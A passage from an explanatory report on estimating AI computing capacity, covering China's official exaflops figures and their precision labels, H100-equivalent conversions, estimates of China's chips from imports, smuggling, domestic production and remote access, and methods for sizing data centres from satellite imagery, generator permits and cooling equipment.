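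Richardson and colleagues compiled 775 data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion, and used project value as a proxy for compute. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects described as involving AI, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese-operated projects accounted for 5% of the total value, which the researchers consider an underestimate.

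The American share could well be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. American companies ran 75% of the remainder. But the sample may not be representative, because the researchers first searched each country for "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies. The total also includes unbuilt data centres.

A later paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, listed on a Chinese site as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), separates three questions about the compute a country "has": how much is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. A map that shows only location covers the first question and can mislead people about the other two.

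### China's official totals

China publishes a national figure for its AI compute, and the United States does not. The unit is the exaflops, a billion billion (10¹⁸) arithmetic operations a second. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from a think tank under the industry ministry, sets out how the think tank calculated an early version:

AI compute = sum over the last six years of (AI chips shipped that year × average performance of a chip that year)

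This is a sales-based estimate like those for electricity, with an assumed service life of six years. CAICT took its shipment data from IDC and a second market research firm, Gartner, so agreement between an official Chinese total and an IDC figure is weak evidence that either is right. The formula also counts a chip as soon as it ships, even if it is still in a warehouse.

CAICT estimated China's total compute in 2020 at 135 exaflops, of which 56 were AI compute. It put China's share of the world's AI compute at 52% and the American share at 19%. These shares are hard to reconcile with more recent accounts. The Chinese government's own report on 2025 ranks the country second, and other estimates give the United States 50% to 75% of global capacity, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

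The bigger difficulty is numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Scientific simulations typically use 64 bits (FP64). FP32 uses 32, and FP16, which is common in AI, uses 16. INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits and is often enough for running a trained model. A chip does more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, and AI chips have special circuits that widen the gap. Without sparsity, Nvidia's H100 peaks at 67 trillion operations per second in FP32 and about 990 trillion in FP16, about 15 times as many.

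In early 2025, Chinese officials appear to have changed the precision at which they measure compute, without drawing attention to it. The National Data Administration's "Digital China" report, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), put the country's total compute at 280 exaflops at the end of 2024 and labelled the figure FP32. AI compute made up 90 of the 280, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Three months later the industry ministry's figure for AI compute was 748 exaflops, as Digital China Summit (2025) reported. An eightfold increase in one quarter is not believable. IDC and the server maker Inspur had already put China's AI compute for 2024 at 725 exaflops, as Gu reported in February 2025, so the ministry had probably moved to a basis similar to theirs.

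Later figures support this. Xinhua (2026) gives 2,185 exaflops for June 2026, labelled FP16, a rise of 177% in a year. That implies 789 exaflops for June 2025, which matches the 788 that *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reported at the time without a label. The 748 from three months earlier is therefore almost certainly FP16 too. The Digital China Summit report also said that the 748 exaflops were 35% of the country's total compute. That implies a total of about 2,140 exaflops, but the total had been 280 a quarter earlier, so the percentage probably came from the old FP32 figures.

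An analyst who missed the change would badly misjudge China's growth. The official figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 looks like an 18-fold increase on the 90 of a year earlier, but it is a 2.2-fold increase on IDC's 725.

News reports can easily omit the label. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, a Chinese-language Xinhua story, labels the 1,590 exaflops as FP16, but Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the same figure in English without the label. Even with the label, some uncertainty remains, because officials have published two totals for June 2026. One is the 2,185 exaflops above, and the other is 2,400, which the head of a state data institute gave in August, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The second total is 10% higher and is the one that continues the series containing the 1,590 figure.

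### Converting 1,590 exaflops

One way to make the official figure usable is to convert it into the number of H100s with the same peak performance. This number depends almost entirely on the numerical precision.

| If the 1,590 exaflops were in | Peak of one H100, in trillions of operations a second | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 1,979 | 0.8 million |
| FP16 | 990 | 1.6 million |
| FP32 | 67 | 24 million |
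| FP64 | 34 | 47 million |

The FP16 row is the right one, so the figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s:

1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million

This is also an estimate in H100e, the unit based on 8-bit operations, as long as China's other chips are, like the H100, twice as fast in INT8 as in FP16. If officials added up manufacturers' figures that assume sparsity, the estimate halves to 0.8 million. Neither estimate measures how many of the chips are in use.

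The same 1.6 million H100s would be far slower in FP64, the precision the Top500 uses to rank the world's fastest supercomputers. At 34 trillion operations per second each, they would reach 55 exaflops, or about 108 if the chip's special matrix circuits did the FP64 work. Chips designed only for AI may do worse.

The *South China Morning Post* has tried this conversion too. When the ministry announced 1,882 exaflops for March 2026, the newspaper reported, in an article republished by The Star, that this was more than 6,000 times China's compute in the Top500, but that the two were not directly comparable. It estimated that the figure would fall to roughly 120 to 230 exaflops on the ranking's standard, which amounts to dividing by 8 to 16, but gave no source or method. On an H100 the divisor would be between 15 and 29, which gives 65 to 130 exaflops, so the newspaper's lower figure is plausible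 and its upper one looks too high.

No single divisor is right for a whole country, because the ratio depends on the hardware. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer without GPUs, is the fastest machine in the November 2026 Top500. It reaches 2.198 exaflops in FP64 and is only 3.6 times as fast when it mixes in lower precisions (Shilov, 2026, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*). It ranks only fourth on the mixed-precision test (Tom's Hardware, *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*).

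Even a perfect conversion would not make the official total comparable with the ranking. The 500 ranked machines total 19.57 exaflops, based on the speed each one reached on a test problem. The Chinese total adds up the theoretical peak speeds of chips across the country, many of which could never work together on one problem. According to Global Times, a national platform that monitors 1,129 Chinese computing facilities could schedule 110 exaflops for shared use at the end of 2025, which is 7% of the official figure if both are in FP16.

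The ranking also depends on who enters it. China had stopped submitting its best machines as tensions with the United States grew, according to Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders. The newspaper's ratio of 6,000 implies that the Chinese machines on the list in November 2025 totalled about 0.3 exaflops. LineShine, which joined the list in June 2026, scores seven times that total.

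## Counting chips and announced clusters, 2022 to 2026

Epoch AI runs a database of GPU clusters, groups of AI chips linked so that they can work on one task. Unlike the Top500, the database does not need the owners' cooperation, because Epoch AI's researchers find clusters through model training reports, news articles, press releases and web searches. Epoch AI also runs a chip sales database, which uses company revenue to estimate how many chips exist. The cluster database gives locations for a small part of the world's AI compute, while the sales database covers most of the total but contains no locations.

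### Lists of announced clusters

A list of known clusters works well for tracking the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced one such list, found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months and their power requirements every 13 months. Companies often announce their biggest clusters, so the trend among the leaders can be roughly right even if the list misses thousands of smaller ones.

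The list is much less useful for estimating totals. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2025 it covered 10–20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power. Coverage was 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple, and averaged 15% across eight major companies. Dividing each company's listed compute by that average would give almost three times the real figure for Meta and two thirds of it for Amazon. Custom chips are covered especially poorly, as the list includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs but between 20% and 37% of Nvidia's H100s.

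Epoch AI's list includes only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the list covers 10–20% of China's total computing power, based on IDC's estimate of that total. The difference suggests either that the Chinese clusters on the list run mainly on other chips or that IDC's total is too low.

Epoch AI also hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, because it worries that owners would otherwise take the information offline. It did this after reports that Chinese organisations had become less open as American think tanks wrote more about them. A cluster of 14,900 chips therefore appears as 10,000 and one of 15,000 as 20,000, an error of about a third in either direction.

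When an owner substantially upgrades a cluster, Epoch AI creates a new entry in its dataset and links it to the old one, so adding up all the entries counts some chips twice. China has 15% of the listed performance in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but a cluster's location does not show who uses it.

### Chip counts from company revenue

Epoch AI published its chip sales database on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total was more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the database as the most complete public picture of the world's AI compute.

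For Nvidia, the researchers start with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. They split this among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divide each model's revenue by an estimated price, as shipment trackers often do. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its "Hopper" generation, the H100 and H200. That is 5.0 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

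Nvidia has given unusually good figures for checking this method. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors partly cancelled, so the estimated total was only 2% too low. But Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast as Hopper chips, so the estimated compute was about 7% too low.

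Amazon's chips were harder to count, because the company designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres and does not report revenue for them in the same way. Epoch AI first estimated that 2.5 million Trainium2 chips existed, based partly on satellite analysis of two large sites that together held about 1 million. In February 2026 Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million. The original estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, mostly because Epoch AI had assumed the two sites held 40% of the chips when they held about 70%.

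Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was about $264 billion from February 2022 to October 2025, and $111 billion of that came in the last nine months. If chips take three months to install, at least 14% of the hardware sold over the whole period, by value, was not yet running at the end of it. The lag would matter much less if sales were flat.

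The totals are cumulative, so a chip that has failed stays in the count. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, and its Nvidia series starts in 2022, so the oldest chips in it may already be out of service. Including them has a limited effect so far, because older chips are slower and companies bought far fewer of them.

### China's chips, part by part

Chinese companies publish little about their chips and have strong reasons to hide some of them. In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the analyst Aqib Zakaria adds up the AI compute that Chinese organisations obtain through all routes.

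| Source of compute | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors are independent, this is wider than a 90% range, which would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

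Legal imports are the most reliable part, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and Zakaria could use Epoch AI's sales data. The largest item is about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100e. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits and sold it to China until April 2025.

Huawei makes more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in the estimate. Zakaria considers this part more reliable than the figures for smuggling and remote access, but public estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. If the department were right, China's domestic total would be at most about 530,000 H100e, below the bottom of Zakaria's range. Epoch AI thinks the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.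 Zakaria also warns that nobody has established whether Chinese chips deliver the performance on their data sheets.

Remote access means renting chips in other countries, which lets a Chinese company use hardware that it could not legally import. Zakaria estimated the size of the clusters that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia, the largest of which was a ByteDance project with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. All four major American cloud providers declined to tell him what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

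The range for Chinese rentals of US cloud compute could easily be wider. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), Cassia King started from the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips in China, chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, and capacity set aside for American AI labs. That left about 9 million, which she treats as the ceiling on Chinese rentals, with a floor of 670,000. Zakaria's central estimate is much nearer the floor.

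Zakaria did not subtract chips that had burned out. Even if every chip that China legally bought before October 2023 had failed, the total would fall by only 8%. Failures among smuggled chips could matter more, since Nvidia does not service them. Excluding chips accessed remotely, the estimate for chips inside China is about 1.8 million H100e. That is close to China's official total for the end of 2025, which converts to 1.6 million H100e.

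### How one prosecution moved the smuggling estimate

The estimates of smuggled chips build on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. They multiplied the number of vendors on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adopts this method, assuming 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 in all. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor, which vary almost 60-fold.

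Researchers use Monte Carlo simulations to combine such ranges. They assign probabilities to the possible values of each unknown, draw one value at random for each, and calculate the total. They repeat this many times and report the median, with the range that contains the middle 90% of results. Zakaria ran 200,000 draws for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000. He added CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 as if each were an H100. Epoch AI converts the same chips to 103,000 H100e, because about a third were probably the older A100.

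The median for 2025 was 240,000 until US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. Zakaria then raised the lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000. The simulation's output depends on the ranges its author chooses, but this revision added only 72,000 H100e, about 2.5% of the estimate for all of China's compute.

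Epoch AI's own estimate, published on 29 April 2026, is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers used two methods. The first starts from alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The researchers assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at 530,000. The second method uses the number of vendors in China and their sales, as CNAS did, and gave 700,000. The two methods are not fully independent because they share some cases.

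Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and neither is settled. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e, but the indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for another 111,000 H100e. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies its chips reached China. If the missing chips are still in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers, they belong under remote access, and also listing them as smuggled would count them twice.

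Customs records provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the missing servers held as many chips per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e. The gap supports the view that smuggling is large, but some of the servers may not have held AI chips, and the records cover only one route.

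### Counting workloads instead of chips

The day after Zakaria's estimate, a colleague, Nick Corvino, estimated the same quantity from demand in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He works out roughly how much computing China's AI services and training runs need, then how many chips that would take. By his calculation, inference would take 237,000 H100e working continuously. He estimates that chips serving users are busy only 55% of the time, so inference needs about 431,000 H100e.

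For training, Corvino took the computing time that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised it by half, because he thought Chinese labs under-report. Adding estimates for the other labs gave a national total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, which implies 128,000 H100e. Inference and training together come to about 558,000 H100e.

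He then divided by 20%, the share of China's whole fleet that he took to be in use, to allow for chips in reserve, in transit or not yet online:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished, and their agreement is striking. It is still weak confirmation, because the 20% utilisation rate came from conversations and from what others commonly propose. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Varying the rate between about 12% and 31% reproduces Zakaria's whole range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the demand-side method could have agreed with almost any supply-side figure in that range.

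According to the article, a change of one percentage point in fleet utilisation moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100e, but that is the average over the range from 10% to 30%. The effect is smaller near the central estimate, where going from 20% to 21% lowers the total by 133,000 and going from 20% to 19% raises it by 147,000. It is far larger near 10%, where going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 507,000.

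A more serious problem is that Corvino describes the 20% as the share of the installed fleet "operating at a given moment", but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between user requests or between training runs. Averaged over a year, the chips computing would be 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure and below the bottom of Zakaria's range. The published figure is right only if the 20% refers to chips assigned to a job, whether or not they are busy.

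Some of the workload estimates are guesses too. Corvino put surveillance, military and industrial uses at 45,000 H100e and had the least confidence in that number. He also acknowledged that he and Zakaria could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. Still, the agreement between their estimates makes it less likely that the true figure is ten times higher or lower, and Zakaria claimed little more than that for his own estimate.

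### The Institute for Progress estimate

ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reported that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e and projected 8.8 million for 2027. The estimate covers the same four sources as Zakaria's but is 1.8 million higher.

Going by published shares, legal imports and Chinese-made chips account for about 70% of the gap. Remote access supplies 24% of China's compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, and smuggled chips supply about a fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. These shares work out to about 1.1 million H100e of remote access, almost the same as Zakaria's figure, and 0.9 million of smuggled chips, twice his. That leaves 2.6 million for legal imports and Chinese-made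 chips, compared with 1.4 million in his estimate.

The difference in dates probably explains much of this. Zakaria's counts mostly stop at the end of 2025, and for some smaller Chinese chip makers in mid-2025. Legal imports are unlikely to have grown much since then, because China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States now allows. Chinese production is the more likely source of growth. Huawei planned to double its output of the Ascend 910C in 2026, and nine months at twice the 2025 rate would add about 0.7 million H100e. But Epoch AI identifies a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, as the main limit on Huawei's production, so Huawei may have fallen behind its plan. Even if Huawei met it, other chip makers or different assumptions would have to account for about 0.5 million H100e.

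The smuggling figures are easier to reconcile. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e for the end of 2025 is about 260,000 below the Institute for Progress's figure. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100e in 2025 alone, so a little over six months of smuggling at that rate would make up the difference.

The figure for remote access may already be out of date. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require overseas companies with Nvidia hardware to get a licence before leasing significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those already leasing to Chinese companies have until February to get a licence or drop these customers. China could lose much of the quarter of its compute that it accesses remotely, even if no chips move, though Mint reports that the rule may also set off a rush to smuggle the chips into China.

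Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use remote chips for large training runs because of long-distance communication delays, but later evidence suggests they can. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies have built sophisticated operations for training models overseas, and that Tencent's president expects the new restrictions to slow the company's model training.

### Where H100e misleads

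All of these totals depend on H100e, which measures only peak arithmetic and can badly misrepresent a chip. The H20, for example, counts as only 0.15 H100e but has unusually high memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Generating text for users requires reading the model's parameters from memory over and over, so memory bandwidth often limits a chip's speed more than arithmetic does. Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at this work.

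If each of China's 1.5 million H20s counted as one H100, Zakaria's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. The increase would be larger than his estimate for all Chinese-made chips. The higher total would be more relevant to how many users China could serve. H20s matter much less for training, and excluding them would lower the total only to 2.6 million.

H100e can also overstate how useful a chip is. Nvidia's H800 counts as a full H100 although Nvidia slowed the connections between chips, and large training runs depend on those connections. Adding up H100e also treats ten slow chips as equal to one chip that is ten times faster. Huang has made a similar argument, that China could make up for weaker chips by linking four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more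 than any American lab does, which is difficult while they compete with one another for supply.

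## Estimating a site from satellite images and permits, from 2025

Lists of announced clusters omit those that companies keep quiet, and sales data don't include locations. To fill these gaps, Epoch AI launched a database in November 2025 in which it estimates whole data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the first version, which covered 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered to customers by then. The database has since grown to 96 sites.

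### Finding and recognising a site

Most data centre discoveries start with a rough lead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one that began with a *New York Times* report on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County. Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Identifying buildings this way works best for companies that reuse the same design.

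AI data centres are recognisable from above mainly because of the heat they produce. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large cooling units outdoors. In an evaporative cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates into outside air, which cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit that blows outside air over its coils and evaporates no water. A tower has a few very large fans, while a chiller has many small ones, such as the 24 on each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

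Epoch AI looks for cooling units together with backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by an imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, explains how to tell the parts apart. Backup generators are plain rectangles in rows, without the fans that mark cooling units. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

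Most of these features are visible in images with 50 cm pixels, but counting a chiller's fans requires pixels of 30 cm or smaller. The rules are less reliable abroad, since substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors. The rules also fail for Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside.

Satellite images cannot show what a data centre is for. Epoch AI had counted five Meta data centres and a tent building as part of Prometheus, Meta's AI site in Ohio. In April 2026 it learned from an industry expert familiar with the project that the five were not the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s, and that the tent was not for AI. Epoch AI removed all six from its estimate, which cut the site's projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, according to its *Changelog*.

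### Dating construction

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Researchers buy sharper images to see cooling equipment. Determining when the computers inside a finished building start running is harder.

Epoch AI uses rules of thumb to estimate when a data centre building opened. Its *Google Omaha* dates the opening of the first building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, to April 2024, six months after the roof was complete. It dates the opening of Building 2 to November 2024, eight months after that building's roof was complete, when the cooling towers looked just finished. At another Google site, Epoch AI used vapour rising from the cooling towers, which is better evidence because it means that something inside is producing heat.

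The date for Building 2 in Omaha may be slightly early. *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft permit document from Nebraska's environment agency (NDEE), lists 16 of the building's 40 main backup generators as installed in 2025. A building can open before all its generators are in place, but this one probably did not reach full capacity until 2025.

The error at Abilene was larger. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four of the site's eight buildings were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI went back to counting two buildings. Its estimate had been twice the true figure. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in an image from 24 March, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two.

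Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates those two buildings to late May. It dates Buildings 7 and 8 to 1 November, because Building 8 looked about as far along in March as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 took another seven months. Oracle has given no date for Buildings 7 and 8, so the timing of a quarter of the site's listed 824 MW of IT power depends on this comparison.

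The accuracy of early forecasts was mixed. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open in March 2026. On 16 April, Microsoft announced that it had opened. Epoch AI also forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. On the current dates, the site passed 1 GW only with Buildings 7 and 8, about four months late.

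Company announcements can be less accurate. Khazna, which builds data centres in the Gulf, announced on 21 April 2025 that it had completed the steel structures of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But it had promised in October 2024 that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

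### Generator permits

Data centres in the United States normally need air quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permits give the number and size of the generators, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner. Permits can be hard to find by company name. For example, the permit for Google's Omaha site is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC.

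Companies often size their generators to power the whole site, so their total capacity can indicate peak facility power. This works quite well at Omaha. The agency's document lists 81 main generators for the first two buildings, which can burn fuel with 2,016 million BTU of energy an hour, or 591 MW. Large diesel generators turn roughly 35% to 40% of that energy into electricity, which gives 207 to 236 MW. Epoch AI lists 158 MW of IT power for the two buildings, or 190 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, so the generators could power both buildings with about 10% to 25% to spare.

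An analyst who used the site's 2023 construction permit instead of its operating permit would have got a very different answer. The construction permit allowed 176 main generators, enough for about 440 to 500 MW, but by August 2025 the company had installed fewer than half of them, and the operating permit lists only those. The construction permit was a better guide to what the site might become, since Epoch AI projects five buildings and 395 MW of IT power there by 2028.

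In July 2026 the state proposed to allow another 76 main generators and 24 cooling towers, according to a notice in the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*. Two months earlier, the land for Buildings 4 and 5 had been cleared but was still empty.

Fuel limits are even easier to misread. The construction permit let the Omaha site burn 844,550 gallons of diesel a year, and the operating permit lowers this to 391,607. The company asked for the lower limit so that it could stay in a less demanding permit class, not because the site had shrunk. The new limit would let every main generator run at full load for only about 27 hours a year, so it can't be used to estimate the site's normal electricity use.

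Some sites also have much less backup capacity than their peak load, and Epoch AI says this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. A company may accept this for chips that only train models, since it can restart a training run after a power cut. An analyst who assumed full backup would underestimate such a site's peak load, perhaps badly.

A permit can also understate what is on a site if the company has installed more than the permit allows. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had permission for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12.

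### The cooling model

To build the cooling model, Epoch AI's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that predict a unit's cooling capacity from visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas. The next steps are

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

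facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling equipment must remove along with the computers' heat. The equipment doesn't have to remove heat equal to the whole facility's power, so the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. With a peak PUE of 1.4, cooling equipment that can remove 140 MW of heat could serve 100 to 140 MW of computers.

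Epoch AI's default peak PUEs are 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, based partly on averages over time. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more, and SemiAnalysis uses 1.35 for a typical site that rents space to other companies. PUE also depends on climate and cooling type. At a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer reports 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated facility power at about 2 GW because the summers are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling.

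The model also assumes that cooling capacity roughly matches what the computers need. Spare units, or units installed early for a later expansion, would make the estimate too high.

### The Omaha check

Google's Omaha site has provided the best published test of the cooling model. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit gives the flow of water through the cooling towers, 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, each "ton" of cooling-tower capacity corresponds to 3 gallons a minute and to 4,396 W of heat, so

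144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The model's and the permit's figures differ by less than 1%, but it is easy to confuse which buildings they cover. Epoch AI illustrates the 210.5 MW with a picture of one building, which has seven towers with two 5.5 m fans each. The permit's flow covers 14 towers in two buildings, with 5,160 gallons a minute for each of the 28 fans. The permit therefore implies a capacity of about 106 MW for one building's seven towers.

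The near-perfect agreement holds only if the model's 210.5 MW also covers both buildings. It probably does, because Epoch AI lists just 79 MW of IT power for each building. Treating 210.5 MW as the capacity of a single building would double the estimate for the site.

The permit figure is also not a direct measurement of heat. The convention assumes that water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in a tower. The same flow would remove 169 MW if the water cooled by 8°F, or 254 MW if it cooled by 12°F. The check shows that Epoch AI's formula can reproduce an industry rating from the number and size of the fans, but not how much heat the towers can remove on a hot day.

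Even a near-exact figure for cooling capacity leaves an uncertainty of 10% to 25% in the IT power. Seven towers with a capacity of about 105 MW imply 88 to 105 MW of IT power if the cooling overhead is between 1 and 1.2, but Epoch AI lists 79 MW. The numbers would fit if one tower in seven were a spare and the overhead were about 1.14, though that is a guess.

### Fairwater and the wrong kind of fan

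Epoch AI mistakenly estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin because it applied the cooling tower formula to air-cooled condensers. Microsoft had described a closed water loop cooled by 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. From above, these fans look much like those of cooling towers.

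Scaling up from Omaha explains the size of the error. Each 5.5 m tower fan there accounts for about 7.5 MW of cooling. If capacity rises with fan area, a 6.1 m fan would account for about 9.2 MW and Fairwater's 172 fans for about 1.6 GW, close to the mistaken estimate. This also supports the reading that Omaha's 210.5 MW covers 28 fans, because the same calculation with 14 fans would have put Fairwater above 3 GW.

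Each fan at Fairwater removes much less heat than one at Omaha, because Fairwater's fans cool sealed pipes and no water evaporates. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the building at 369 MW of IT power, or 2.1 MW per fan, compared with 5.6 MW per fan at Omaha. The page no longer lists the cooling model among its sources for the site.

An estimate of 1.5 GW was obviously wrong, but a misreading that overstated a site's power by half might well have gone unnoticed.

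Epoch AI's power forecast for the whole Fairwater site has fallen only slightly, although the planned number of buildings has nearly tripled. *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (Epoch AI, November 2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027, when the fourth building would open, and described this figure as more speculative than its other estimates. By May 2026, images showed Microsoft preparing land for nine further buildings instead of two. Epoch AI now projects 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, which is 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. That date is about half a year later than in the November forecast.

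### From power to chips

If a company has disclosed how many chips a building holds, Epoch AI can calculate its IT power without using the cooling equipment:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

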